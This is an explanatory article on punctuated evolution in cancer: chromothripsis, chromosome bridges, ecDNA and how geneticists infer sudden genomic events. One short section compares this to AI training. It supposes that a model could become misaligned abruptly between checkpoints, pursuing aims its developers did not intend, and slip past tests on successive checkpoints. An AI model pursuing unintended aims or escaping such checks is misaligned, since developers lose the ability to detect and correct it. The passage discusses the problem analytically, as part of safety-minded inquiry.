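# Punctuated tumour evolution: chromothripsis, whole-genome doubling, and sudden change in trained models

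## Gradual and punctuated evolution in tumours

In cancer research, punctuated evolution is change in which many genetic alterations arise in a short burst, between long periods with fewer changes. In gradual evolution, many small mutations accumulate one after another over years. For decades, most biologists thought tumours normally evolved gradually. This view was challenged in 2011, when sequencing revealed tumours in which a chromosome seemed to have shattered and rejoined in a single episode, now called chromothripsis. Few researchers today think tumours evolve in only one of the two ways. Researchers disagree about which alterations come in bursts, how common the bursts are, and how much they affect the course of the disease.

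### Cancer as evolution among body cells

A human cell carries its DNA in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one member of each pair from each parent. Every time the cell divides, it copies this DNA and makes a few mistakes. A mutation is a lasting change in the DNA caused by a copying mistake or by damage. It may alter one letter of the sequence, or remove, repeat or move a stretch millions of letters long. Geneticists describe many of the larger changes by copy number, the number of copies of a stretch of DNA that a cell carries, which is normally two. A deletion reduces it to one or zero. Whole-genome doubling, the other major sudden event in tumours, raises it from two to four across the genome.

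Mutation is enough to start evolution inside a body. *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes*, a 2020 survey of many tumour types, gives three preconditions for Darwinian evolution: the members of a population vary, their offspring inherit the variation, and they compete to survive. The cells of a tissue meet all three. Under selection, some cells leave more descendants than others because of a trait they have inherited. A driver mutation helps a cell's descendants outgrow their neighbours. The other mutations are passengers, which spread only because they are in the same cell as a driver. In common solid tumours, a few dozen genes carry small mutations likely to alter their proteins, and a typical tumour has between two and eight drivers. Whether a mutation is a driver depends on the tissue. Graham and Sottoriva, in *Measuring cancer evolution from the genome*, give the example of the gene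 APC. Losing it gives a clear advantage to a cell in the intestine but none to a cell in the lung, though the mutation presumably occurs about equally often in both tissues.

A clone is all the cells descended from one ancestor, and a subclone is a later branch within it. The most recent common ancestor of a tumour is the last cell from which all its sampled cells descend. Geneticists can reconstruct some of a tumour's history from samples taken in a single operation, because a mutation found in every sampled cell was usually present in the common ancestor, while one found in only some of them arose later.

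Driver mutations work in two main ways. Some keep a growth-promoting gene permanently active, as happens with KRAS and the other ras genes. Others disable a tumour suppressor, a gene that restrains growth. A cell has two copies of each suppressor and usually has to lose both. The second copy is often lost through loss of heterozygosity, in which a cell loses one parent's version of a stretch of DNA and normally cannot regain it. TP53 is the suppressor that matters most to the argument about bursts. Its protein stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or causes it to self-destruct. Without that protein, a cell with broken or surplus chromosomes is much more likely to survive and divide again.

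### The gradual model: from polyp to bowel cancer

The gradual model took shape in studies of the bowel, where most cancers appear to grow out of polyps (adenomas, benign growths of the lining) and surgeons remove growths at every stage. In *Genetic alterations during colorectal-tumor development* (1988), Bert Vogelstein and colleagues looked for four alterations in 80 polyps and 92 cancers. They found mutations in the ras genes in 9% of polyps under a centimetre, 58% of larger polyps and 47% of cancers. Loss of a region of chromosome 18 rose from 11–13% in the earlier polyps to 47% in advanced polyps and 73% in cancers. Loss from the short arm of chromosome 17, where TP53 lies, appeared in 75% of cancers and seldom before that stage. By contrast, in patients without an inherited polyp disease, loss from chromosome 5, where APC lies, was nearly as common in polyps (29%) as in cancers (35%),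 as one would expect of an early event.

Eric Fearon and Vogelstein built these findings into a general model in 1990. According to *A genetic model for colorectal tumorigenesis*, a malignant tumour needs mutations in at least four or five genes, and a benign one needs fewer. The alterations tend to occur in a preferred order, but their number matters more than the order. In the textbook version, loss of APC starts a small polyp, a KRAS mutation enlarges it, and further losses, including that of TP53, turn it into invasive cancer. The review *Genetic, Epidemiological, Clinical, and Therapeutic Trajectories in Colon and Rectal Cancers* gives 10 to 15 years for the progression from polyp to cancer. Most polyps never become cancer, and *Mutational analysis of driver genes defines the colorectal adenoma* notes that nobody can yet predict which ones will.

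Mutations with weak effects can be enough to produce slow growth of this kind. *Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression* uses a mathematical model to estimate the advantage from a typical driver at 0.004, which means the driver widens the gap between a cell's chance of dividing and its chance of dying by about 0.4 percentage points. A clone with one such driver would need about 170 rounds of division to double in size, or roughly two or three years at one or two rounds a week. A second driver of the same strength would halve that time. Over decades, as the clone gains more drivers, this small advantage can compound to produce a mass of billions of cells.

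The 1988 counts come from different growths in different people, and nobody followed a single polyp as it developed. They therefore give the average order of events, but not the time between them in any one tumour. Two losses that occurred years apart in one patient could have occurred together in another.

Later sequencing partly supports this. In *The evolutionary landscape of colorectal tumorigenesis*, Cross, Kovac and colleagues (2018) sampled several regions of each of 24 benign and malignant bowel tumours. Advanced polyps often had driver mutations in only some of their cells, which fits slow competition among subclones. The cancers differed in having widespread gains and losses of whole chromosomes, which the entire tumour nearly always shared and which had often accumulated in a punctuated fashion. The sequence also begins less simply than the scheme suggests. The commentary *Many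 are called but few are chosen* reports that, in a group of 107 patients with both polyps and bowel cancer, about 30% of the polyps had grown from several clones, and that these polyps tended to be smaller and less dangerous. If one clone later takes over such a polyp, the common ancestor of the eventual cancer is either one of the polyp's several founding cells or a later descendant of one.

### A vocabulary borrowed from the fossil record

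The term "punctuated" came into cancer research from palaeontology. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium to explain why new species often appear abruptly in the fossil record, without intermediate forms before them, and then change little for long periods. In their account, a small group becomes cut off from the rest of its species and changes step by step, without any genetic leap. Its descendants leave plenty of fossils once they spread, but the intermediates are too few and too local to leave many.

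In 1940, the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt proposed that a new species could begin with one large mutation. He called the carriers of such mutations "hopeful monsters". Biologists call evolution by such leaps saltation. The review *Chromoanagenesis* points out that Goldschmidt still accepted that small mutations accumulate within a species.

Cancer researchers have often conflated punctuated equilibrium with saltation, which Graham and Sottoriva distinguish. Punctuated equilibrium is an abrupt change in form while genes change gradually, whereas saltation is an abrupt change in the genes themselves. By these definitions, chromothripsis and genome doubling are saltations of the kind Goldschmidt proposed, although they are usually called "punctuated", Eldredge and Gould's term. Vendramin, Litchfield and Swanton (2021), in *Cancer evolution*, explicitly make the comparison with Goldschmidt,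 but note that most large genomic jumps harm the cell and only rarely does one produce a viable "monster". Sequenced tumours come from cells that survived, so the failed jumps are almost absent from the data.

The fossil comparison holds in one important respect: a tumour sample, like the fossil record, is an incomplete record of the past. Intermediate clones may have existed, stayed small and died out before the sample was taken. Graham and Sottoriva note that in leukaemia, clones with intermediate sets of mutations are present only at very low frequency, and a coarser sample would have missed them. The absence of intermediate clones from a sample is therefore weak evidence that the tumour evolved in a sudden jump.

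The analogy with punctuated equilibrium is misleading in nearly all other respects. Eldredge and Gould's theory concerns species, which are populations of organisms that split, spread and persist over geological time. The claim about cancer concerns lineages of cells that reproduce asexually inside one patient. A change that looks sudden in the fossil record can span a great many generations, whereas a sudden change in a tumour can happen in one cell division. A drastically altered cell also has only to divide to reproduce, while a drastically altered animal would have to find a mate. Resolving the palaeontologists' dispute either way would not make punctuated evolution in tumours any more or less likely.

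Bursts of change do not put Darwinian selection in doubt. Cross, Graham and Wright (2016), in *New paradigms in clonal evolution*, proposed a hybrid model for cancer, which later authors describe as a series of phases of stasis, gradual change and punctuation. Lagache, Salzet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Darwin*, state that a burst only concentrates the supply of variation into a short time, and that selection and chance then determine which variants persist, as usual. They also stress that bursts can occur early, during progression or at relapse.

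### Three claims under one word

"Punctuated evolution" in a tumour may mean that many alterations in its genome arose at once, that the fitness of a clone of cells (its capacity to outgrow its neighbours) rose suddenly, or that the disease advanced suddenly in the patient. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Of the three claims, the best supported is that many alterations can arise at once, because researchers have watched it happen. In *Reconstructing single cell karyotype alterations in colorectal cancer*, Bollen, Stelloo and colleagues (2021) grew organoids, small three-dimensional cultures, from patients' bowel cancers, filmed the cells dividing and then sequenced each one. A single faulty division produced drastic changes across the whole set of chromosomes. This shows that such changes can happen in human cancer cells, but a culture cannot show how often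 they happen in patients. Single-letter mutations, which are central to the gradual model, do not always arise steadily either. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* cites cell-culture work on the APOBEC enzymes, which edit DNA and can cause mutations. Otherwise identical cultures gained these mutations at rates that differed more than a hundredfold.

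A jump in fitness is harder to establish. Vendramin and colleagues argue that a burst could in principle deliver several drivers together and increase a clone's fitness more than small steps would have, but a burst usually damages the cell. Fitness can also jump without a burst. Small mutations that knock out both copies of APC are enough to turn normal intestinal tissue into a polyp. Some drivers may also increase fitness only in combination, so that a lineage accumulates them steadily for years and begins to expand when it acquires the last one. The size of the jumps is uncertain. In measurements from intestinal crypts, the tiny pits where the intestine's stem cells live, APC and KRAS mutations nearly doubled a stem cell's chance of replacing its neighbour, a far larger effect than an advantage of 0.4%. However, the first figure describes competition inside a crypt of fixed size and the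 second describes competition in a growing tumour, where Graham and Sottoriva acknowledge that direct measurements are lacking.

Barrett's oesophagus suggests that many genetic alterations can arise together without any sudden advance of the disease. In this condition, the lining of the lower gullet comes to resemble that of the intestine, usually after years of acid reflux. It raises the risk of cancer but is not itself cancer. Graham and Sottoriva point to Barrett's tissue in which copy number is grossly abnormal but much the same from cell to cell, and they take this uniformity as a sign of large, abrupt mutations.

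A tumour's effects can also change suddenly without a corresponding genetic event. A bowel cancer, for example, can grow slowly for years without symptoms and then block the bowel within days. The step to malignancy seen under the microscope need not coincide with a new clone either. The study *Malignant transformation and genetic alterations are uncoupled in early colorectal cancer progression* took several samples from polyps with a cancer growing inside them. In one case, the cancer contained clones from separate branches of the family tree, and one of these clones was most closely related to a clone found only in the neighbouring polyp.

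### Why the question also arises for AI models

Developers of AI models face a similar question. A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In each training step, a program scores the model's output on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that should improve the score. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and often train a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Small training steps do not guarantee that misalignment develops gradually, just as small mutations in APC do not guarantee a gradual change in the bowel, so tests on successive checkpoints may not catch it while it is still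 slight. The two processes are alike only in form, since training involves no population of competing cells. Only experiments on models can show whether a change in the weights, a visible change in behaviour and actual harm occur together or far apart.

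## How a chromosome shatters and is rejoined

The best-documented route to chromothripsis starts when one chromosome lags behind the others during cell division, which is a common mistake. The cell encloses that chromosome in a small, fragile nucleus of its own, called a micronucleus, where its DNA is copied poorly and can break into dozens of pieces. Enzymes then join many of the pieces in near-random order, and the cell loses others. A second route starts with a chromosome stretched like a bridge between two daughter cells. Biologists have watched both happen in living cells and then sequenced the resulting DNA.

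### From a lagging chromosome to a scrambled one

Before a cell divides, it copies each chromosome into two identical chromatids, which stay attached at a point called the centromere. Protein fibres called microtubules attach to the centromeres and pull the two chromatids to opposite ends of the cell. A chromatid with a faulty attachment can lag in the middle while the rest separate. A broken-off piece with no centromere also tends to stay behind, because the fibres cannot attach to it. An envelope then forms around the stray DNA outside the main nucleus, creating a micronucleus that is typically a sixth to a third of the size of the main nucleus (Duan, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Micronuclei*).

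Such mistakes are frequent even in non-cancerous cells. Cosenza, Gaiatto and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of chromosome instability unveiled by coupled imaging and genomics*, examined 1,750 divisions in MCF10A cells, a line grown from normal breast tissue. Chromosomes lagged in 6.2% of the divisions and formed bridges in 5.1%. About a third of the divisions with a lagging chromosome produced at least one daughter cell with a micronucleus.

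The envelope of a micronucleus is faulty from the start. Proteins that copy and repair DNA enter a normal nucleus through many pores in its envelope. *Small but mighty* (Kwon, Leibowitz and Lee, 2020) attributes the fault to the microtubules around a lagging chromosome, which seem to prevent pores and some structural proteins from assembling there. The pores formed when researchers dissolved the microtubules, and the envelopes did not rupture when they made micronuclei form away from the microtubules. With too few pores, too few copying proteins reach the DNA. *Mechanisms Generating Cancer Genome Complexity from a Single Cell Division Error* (Umbreit, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that DNA copying in intact micronuclei was a median of 27% of that in the main nucleus.

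The envelope also tears in more than half of micronuclei within one cell cycle of their forming, according to Papathanasiou, Mynhier and colleagues (2023), in *Heritable transcriptional defects from aberrations of nuclear architecture*. This exposes the DNA to the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which contains enzymes that cut DNA. But Zhang, Spektor and colleagues (2015), in *Chromothripsis from DNA Damage in Micronuclei*, found no significant damage in ruptured micronuclei before the cell began to copy its DNA and frequent damage afterwards, so DNA seems to be much more vulnerable when it is only partly copied.

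More damage follows when the cell next divides. All its nuclear envelopes dissolve, exposing the half-copied chromosome to copying proteins that had been confined to the main nucleus. Umbreit and colleagues saw a burst of copying on that chromosome, at a stage when a cell should not be copying DNA, and damage rose about tenfold. When they sequenced cells whose micronuclei had stayed intact, they found extensive chromothripsis-type rearrangements in one cell in ten before the division and in eight of nine pairs of daughter cells after it. Much of the shattering may therefore happen at this second division, even when the micronucleus has never ruptured.

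Papathanasiou and colleagues report that about 40% of chromosomes from micronuclei then enter the main nucleus of a daughter cell. Others stay outside and may form a new micronucleus. In the main nucleus, the full set of repair enzymes can reach the broken DNA. One of the cell's main repair methods, non-homologous end joining, connects two broken ends whether or not they belong together. This usually works after a single break, because the only loose ends nearby are the two that the break created. When dozens of pieces are loose at once, the enzymes join them in almost any order, and some back to front.

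The damage stays on one or a few chromosomes because only the DNA inside the micronucleus goes through this process, while the rest of the genome is in a nucleus with a working envelope. The review *Chromothripsis* points out that a severe outside agent, which researchers first suspected, would break DNA across the whole genome.

### Filming cells and sequencing their daughters

Until 2015, the link between micronuclei and chromothripsis was indirect. Researchers had seen damaged DNA in micronuclei and scrambled chromosomes in tumours, but nobody had observed one turn into the other. Zhang and colleagues filmed individual cells with micronuclei until the cells divided, then sequenced the two daughter cells separately, a method they called Look-Seq.

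The researchers used RPE-1 cells, a non-cancerous line from the human retina. A drug that temporarily dissolves microtubules made some chromosomes lag. They also suppressed p53, the protein made by TP53, because it would otherwise have stopped many cells from dividing. They put single cells into tiny wells, photographed them every 30 minutes for up to two days, and selected cells whose micronucleus ruptured after DNA copying began. Of these, they kept only the cells whose daughters had no visible micronucleus, a sign that the stray chromosome had entered a main nucleus. This gave nine pairs of daughters to compare with ten control pairs, whose mother cells had no micronucleus.

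The chromosome that had been in the micronucleus was identifiable from the sequence because it was mostly uncopied, which left one daughter cell with more of it than the other. All nine pairs had at least one chromosome with this imbalance, in a ratio of 2:1 or 3:2, and none of the control pairs did. In eight of the nine pairs, rearrangements were concentrated on the unbalanced chromosome, with a median enrichment of 12.5-fold over the other chromosomes.

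The rearrangements had to be interpreted with caution because a single cell contains too little DNA to sequence directly. The DNA must first be copied many times, which creates false rearrangements, mostly short inversions scattered at random. When the researchers excluded all short-range rearrangements, the remaining ones were even more concentrated on the unbalanced chromosome, which is hard to explain as an artefact.

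In one pair, both daughters had an intact chromosome 3 from one parent, while the other parent's chromosome 3 had broken into dozens of fragments. Of the fragments detected, 97% were in one daughter only, so most of the DNA that looked deleted from one had gone to the other. If only one of two such sisters founds a tumour, the fragments that only the other inherited will be missing from the tumour's genome. This explains the alternating copy number by which geneticists recognise chromothripsis in patients. In another pair, chromosomes 4 and 11 had apparently shared a micronucleus and were joined to each other in eight places.

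The fragments sometimes stay together instead of scattering. *Mitotic clustering of pulverized chromosomes from micronuclei* describes live imaging in which the pieces remained clustered throughout division, held by the proteins CIP2A and TOPBP1, and passed to a single daughter cell. A cell that inherits nearly all the pieces can end up with a badly scrambled chromosome but little missing DNA, as some of Zhang and colleagues' daughter cells did.

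The experiment showed that a single faulty division can lead to chromothripsis within one further cell cycle. It could not show how often this happens naturally, because the researchers had induced the micronuclei, suppressed p53 and selected the cells most likely to be damaged. Cosenza and colleagues later used an automated microscope to find cells whose micronuclei had formed spontaneously. They found four cases of chromothripsis among 142 such MCF10A cells, and almost no complex rearrangements among 166 RPE-1 cells, the line Zhang and colleagues had used. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Cosenza and colleagues sequenced cells that still had a micronucleus, and many of these cells may not yet have reached the damaging second division. Even so, most micronuclei that form spontaneously in healthy cells probably do not lead to chromothripsis straight away.

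### Chromosome bridges and the breakage-fusion-bridge cycle

The second route starts when a chromosome loses a telomere, the protective cap that stops repair enzymes from treating its tip as a broken end. This can happen through breakage, or when the caps wear down over many divisions. Barbara McClintock worked out what follows, now called the breakage-fusion-bridge cycle, by studying broken chromosomes in maize. The review *R-loops as a trigger for intra- and extrachromosomal DNA amplification in cancer* describes the steps. The cell copies the uncapped chromosome, and repair enzymes fuse the bare ends of the two copies. The fused chromosome has two centromeres, and when microtubules pull these in opposite directions, it stretches into a bridge between the daughter cells. The bridge breaks at a random point, and each daughter cell receives a chromosome with a new bare end, so the cycle can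 repeat.

To see how this multiplies genes, suppose the genes A, B, C and D run outward from the centromere and the cap beyond D is missing. After the chromosome is copied and the two copies fuse, the order between the two centromeres is A-B-C-D-D-C-B-A. If the bridge breaks between the second C and the second B, one daughter cell gets A-B-C-D-D-C, with two copies of D, and the other gets only A-B. In the next cycle, the first daughter cell's chromosome can fuse with its own copy and break again, leaving one of its descendants with four copies of D.

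Umbreit and colleagues found that chromosome bridges lasted about ten hours, long after the cells had finished dividing, and broke as the daughter cells crawled apart. To test whether stretching mattered, the researchers confined cells to adhesive strips of different lengths. On 300-micrometre strips, bridges stretched to about 160 micrometres and broke. On 100-micrometre strips, they stayed under 50 micrometres, and fewer than 10% broke before the next division. A drug that disables actin, part of the cell's machinery for moving and contracting, stopped the breakage altogether. When the researchers broke bridges by hand with a glass capillary, they got the same mixture of clean breaks and small clusters of fragments as when the cells broke them.

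They then used Look-Seq on 20 pairs of daughter cells isolated about eight hours after a bridge broke. In every pair, one daughter had gained a segment that the other had lost. Most of the damage was modest and close to the break, but four pairs had dense clusters of very short inserted pieces, probably from copying errors.

The worst damage came when a cell with a broken bridge divided again. The stub then went through the same mistimed copying as a chromosome from a micronucleus, and damage rose about fivefold. All three second-generation families the researchers sequenced had chromothripsis-like rearrangements near the original break. Of the 82 divisions they followed, 52% produced cells with micronuclei, compared with none of 82 divisions of neighbouring cells that had never had a bridge. A broken bridge therefore often leads to a micronucleus, where the chromosome can shatter again.

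Umbreit and colleagues tested how long this continued by using the gene-cutting tool CRISPR to create bridges of chromosome 4 and growing 12 large populations, each from a single cell whose bridge had broken. Chromosome 4 was altered in all 12. The populations also had 26 abnormalities involving other chromosomes. Most of these were in only some of a population's cells, so they arose later. In one population, 20 subclones shared a single breakpoint from the first break, and various groups of them had further breakpoints of their own, which had accumulated as the population grew.

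These bridges were artificial, but Cosenza and colleagues found traces of the same sequence of events in a spontaneous case. By comparing two sister cells, they reconstructed two successive breakage-fusion-bridge cycles on one copy of chromosome 14. The first cycle removed the end of the chromosome. The second broke the chromosome again in the next generation, with more complex damage near the new break.

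The "single event" behind a scrambled chromosome may therefore be a cascade that lasts for several cell divisions. In culture this can take only a few days, and a geneticist who sequences the tumour years later would have great difficulty telling it from a single moment. Some cascades last much longer. According to Kwon and colleagues, a broken chromosome escapes the cycle only when it has capped ends and a single centromere and is back in the main nucleus. Until then, each division can cause new damage. A lineage that never reaches this state has chromosomal instability, a lasting high rate of gaining, losing or rearranging chromosomes.

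### The search for the enzyme that cuts

For years, the main candidate for cutting the exposed DNA was TREX1, an enzyme that researchers had seen at ruptured micronuclei. Kwon and colleagues describe conflicting evidence. In one set of experiments, cells without TREX1 had fewer highly complex rearrangements after bridges formed. But Umbreit and colleagues found that bridges broke just as quickly without the enzyme and that the DNA near the break still fragmented. Another problem is that TREX1 trims DNA from an exposed end, so some other enzyme would have to make the first cut.

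Another explanation involves a repair system that normally helps protect DNA. In base excision repair, enzymes remove a damaged letter by cutting one of the two DNA strands. Two such cuts close together on opposite strands can break the molecule. *The Double Face of Base Excision Repair* describes work that traced shattering to these enzymes, chiefly APE1 and APE2 in human cells. *Study Describes Mechanism of Chromosomal Disarray in Cancer Cells* (2022), from Dana-Farber, the Boston cancer institute where some of this research took place, attributes part of the danger to material that spills out of the micronucleus.

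Krupina and colleagues reported the most systematic search in *Chromothripsis and ecDNA initiated by N4BP2 nuclease fragmentation of cytoplasm-exposed chromosomes* (*Science*, December 2025). They used short pieces of RNA to suppress each of the 204 known and putative human nucleases, the enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, and followed the effects by microscopy. The screen identified N4BP2, a barely studied enzyme of the cytoplasm that enters ruptured micronuclei and starts the damage that breaks up the chromosome. Unlike TREX1, which needs an existing end, N4BP2 can cut in the middle of a DNA strand.

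Two further experiments tested whether the enzyme N4BP2 causes shattering. When the researchers removed it from brain cancer cells, shattering fell sharply, according to UC San Diego's announcement, *Scientists Uncover Key Driver of Treatment-Resistant Cancer*. When they forced it into the main nucleus, intact chromosomes broke, even in otherwise healthy cells, whereas N4BP2 confined to the cytoplasm did not damage them. The removal experiment matters more for natural chromothripsis, because N4BP2 does not normally reach the main nucleus. In a laboratory model of high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain cancer, N4BP2 also promoted tumour formation and growth.

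The evidence from patients is weaker. Across more than 10,000 cancer genomes, high N4BP2 activity was associated with chromothripsis and with extra copies of genes. But those measurements come from tumours in which the shattering had already happened, perhaps years before, and a disordered genome could change how much of the enzyme a cell makes. None of this shows that blocking N4BP2 would slow a patient's disease. A blocker could not reverse past shattering, though it might prevent more. The university described the mystery as solved in its announcement, but Clarke and Imieliński (2025) wrote only that N4BP2 "may be responsible" for chromothripsis in their *Science* commentary.

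N4BP2 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing it reduced shattering but, according to the university, did not eliminate it, and the earlier evidence for base excision repair still stands. Umbreit and colleagues also found extensive rearrangements in the daughters of cells whose micronuclei had stayed intact until division. An enzyme that enters through a rupture cannot have started that damage, unless it acts during division, when every nuclear envelope breaks down.

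### Circles made from leftover pieces

Some fragments that do not return to a chromosome survive as circular extrachromosomal DNA (ecDNA), which forms when repair enzymes join the two ends of a fragment or link several fragments into a ring. Large circles are also called double minutes. A circle has no ends, so it needs no telomeres. Zhang and colleagues found four circles, each one to two million letters long, in the two daughter cells with the shattered chromosome 3, which shows that circles can form within one cell division.

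A circle also has no centromere, so a dividing cell has no reliable way to divide the copies evenly between its daughters. If a cell copies its one circle before dividing and each copy goes to either daughter at random, there is a one in two chance that one daughter gets both copies and the other gets none. A lineage that started with one circle and inherited every copy at each division would have 1,024 circles after ten divisions. Real lineages fall far short of that, but if the circle carries a gene that speeds up growth, cells with more copies outgrow the others and the average copy number rises. Gene number can increase much faster this way than through mutations that each add one copy.

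Researchers have linked this process directly to drug resistance in cultured cells. The chemotherapy drug methotrexate blocks an enzyme that dividing cells need, but a cell with extra copies of the enzyme's gene, DHFR, can make enough of it to survive. *Extrachromosomal circular DNA in cancer drug resistance and its potential clinical implications* cites an experiment by Shoshani and colleagues, who sequenced cervical cancer cells as they became resistant. They identified chromothripsis as a major driver of the build-up of DHFR on circular DNA.

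In tumours from patients, the link between shattering and circular DNA is harder to prove. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive analysis of chromothripsis in 2,658 human cancers using whole-genome sequencing*, looked for shattered regions in which copy number switched between low (four or fewer) and very high (ten or more). They found this pattern in 15 patients, or 2% of the tumours with chromothripsis. Four of the suspected circles carried MDM2, a gene whose protein disables p53, and four carried CDK4, which promotes cell division. The true share could be higher, because later rearrangements can hide the pattern.

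As *From ecDNA structure to tumor immune escape and therapeutic resistance* points out, ecDNA circles can form without chromothripsis, and finding both in one tumour does not prove that the shattering produced the circle. To show that, researchers have to reconstruct the breakpoints, establish the order of events or reproduce the process in an experiment. UC San Diego's announcement therefore goes too far in presenting ecDNA in general as a consequence of chromothripsis.

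### Why most of these cells should die

A large chromosome carries more than a thousand genes. Shattering deletes some, cuts through others and separates others from the stretches of DNA that control them. The cell usually still has the matching chromosome from the other parent, but for many genes one working copy is not enough. A cell that has already doubled its genome has more copies and tolerates the loss better. Even an unbroken chromosome may work badly after time in a micronucleus. Papathanasiou and colleagues followed 44 chromosomes that had returned to a main nucleus, and in 12 of them gene activity remained greatly reduced or almost absent.

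The breaks can also kill the cell by activating p53. *Chromoanagenesis* describes a striking association between chromothripsis and inherited p53 mutations in patients with medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour. Loss of p53 might make shattering more likely, or it might only allow cells with shattered chromosomes to survive. Cosenza and colleagues found that chromosomal abnormalities arose about twice as often in cells without working TP53. Either explanation could account for this result, because the count includes only damaged cells that survived long enough to be examined.

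Zhang and colleagues gave the daughter cells in one of their nine pairs extra time to divide. The cell with the scrambled chromosome 8 did not divide, while its sister divided twice. This is only one case, but it is consistent with most cells with a shattered chromosome leaving no descendants. The rare cell that does found a tumour has probably benefited from the damage, for example by losing a tumour suppressor, joining two broken genes into a new one, or forming a DNA circle that carries a growth-promoting gene. Because the other cells leave no tumour to sequence, Zhang and colleagues expect chromothripsis to occur much more often than it appears in tumour genomes.

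## How a single catastrophe is inferred from a finished genome

Geneticists infer chromothripsis, the shattering of a chromosome in a single event, from the tumour's DNA, often years later. They look for many breakpoints clustered on one chromosome and a copy number that alternates between only two values. The main argument for a single event is that rearrangements occurring one at a time should almost never produce this pattern. In 2014, critics showed that such rearrangements sometimes can, so the pattern alone does not prove a single event. Laboratory experiments have since produced the pattern within one cell cycle, and most researchers now accept that chromothripsis is common. Estimates of its frequency range from under 0.5% to 40% of cancers, depending mainly on the data and the rules for counting a case.

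### A leukaemia patient with 42 rearrangements

Stephens, Greenman and colleagues (2011), in *Massive Genomic Rearrangement Acquired in a Single Catastrophic Event during Cancer Development*, described the case that led them to coin the word chromothripsis. They were looking for DNA rearrangements in ten patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of white blood cells. They broke each patient's DNA into fragments of 400 to 500 letters and read 37 letters at each end of every fragment. The ends of a normal fragment match places a few hundred letters apart in the reference human genome. If the ends match places millions of letters apart, or point the wrong way, the fragment contains a breakpoint.

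One patient, a 62-year-old woman who had not yet been treated, had 42 rearrangements involving the long arm of chromosome 4. Of these, 33 connected two places on that arm, and nine connected the arm to small regions of other chromosomes. The rest of her genome was almost intact, apart from a separate deletion on chromosome 13. Along the damaged arm, copy number switched back and forth between one and two. The cells still had both parents' versions of the DNA where the copy number was two, but had lost one parent's version where it was one.

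Her disease progressed rapidly and soon returned after treatment. A second sample, taken 31 months after the first, contained all the original rearrangements and no new ones. Whatever had rearranged the chromosome had therefore stopped before her diagnosis. This rules out a process that was still active, but not one that had continued for years and then ended, so the argument for a single event has to come from the pattern of the rearrangements.

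### One chromosome, two possible histories

*The elusive evidence for chromothripsis* (Kinsella, Patel and Bafna, 2014) gives a small example that shows why the copy numbers matter. A chromosome made of ten equal segments, a to j, shatters. The cell loses segments b, d, f and i, and repair enzymes join the others in the order a, e, −c, −g, −h, j, where a minus sign marks a reversed segment. The new chromosome has five breakpoints. Each surviving segment has a copy number of one, and each lost segment has zero. Shattering alone cannot produce a third value, however many pieces there are.

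Now suppose the same five breakpoints arise one at a time, starting from an intact chromosome. Each comes from a deletion, an inversion (which reverses a stretch of the chromosome) or a tandem duplication (which puts a second copy of a stretch beside the first). For example, the changes could occur in the following order.

| Step | Change | Chromosome afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | a b c d e f g h i j |
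| 1 | Duplicate g h | a b c d e f g h g h i j |
| 2 | Duplicate everything from c to the second g | a b c d e f g h g c d e f g h g h i j |
| 3 | Invert f g h g c | a b c d e −c −g −h −g −f d e f g h g h i j |
| 4 | Delete the first b c d | a e −c −g −h −g −f d e f g h g h i j |
| 5 | Invert the last h i | a e −c −g −h −g −f d e f g h g −i −h j |

The final chromosome contains all five breakpoints of the shattered one, plus two more that the inversions created. Its copy numbers are very different.

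| History | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The stepwise history leaves five different copy numbers, from zero to four, because overlapping duplications copy some segments repeatedly. In a patient, the matching chromosome from the other parent adds one to each copy number, so shattering would leave copy numbers of one and two, as in the leukaemia patient.

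### Why stepwise change seemed unlikely

Retained heterozygosity is a second argument for a single event. When one parent's chromosome shatters and the other's stays intact, the cell keeps both versions of every fragment that survives. Stepwise change does not easily produce this pattern, because an early deletion permanently removes everything between its two ends. Stephens and colleagues found 239 rearrangements on chromosome 15 in SNU-C1, a bowel cancer cell line. One region that still had both parents' versions lay within the span of 21 deletion-type rearrangements, 20 duplication-type ones and 52 inversions. In a stepwise history, that region could have kept both versions only if, before each deletion, an inversion had moved it out of the way or a duplication had made a spare copy. More than 20 separate segments of the chromosome had kept both versions, and the researchers found it very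 difficult to construct a sequence of steps that would have spared them all.

The breaks were also closer together than expected by chance. In the leukaemia patient, seven rearrangements involved one stretch of 30,000 letters and six involved another of 25,000, on an arm more than 100 million letters long. If these breaks had occurred independently over many years, parts of the chromosome would have had to be far more fragile than any known fragile region. This is weaker evidence than the copy numbers, because it is not clear that shattering would produce clusters either. Stephens and colleagues wrote only that clusters would "perhaps" be expected, depending on what caused the damage.

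The pieces appeared to have joined at random. Two pieces of a chromosome can join in four ways, depending on which end of each piece is involved. A deletion leaves one type of join, a tandem duplication leaves another, and inversions leave the other two. The 33 rearrangements within the patient's chromosome arm included 8, 9, 6 and 10 of the four types, close to the equal numbers expected if enzymes join loose ends at random. Pieces that had been tens of millions of letters apart were joined as often as near neighbours.

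Stephens and colleagues also checked that the rearrangements were all on the same chromosome. A mixture of subclones, each with a few rearrangements, could look like one badly damaged chromosome when the DNA of many cells is sequenced together. In TK10, a kidney cancer cell line, they attached coloured probes to five regions of chromosome 5. Every cell they examined had four normal copies of the chromosome and two short, rearranged copies, where the five probes lay side by side, as expected from the sequence. The shattering had therefore affected one chromosome, which the cells later duplicated.

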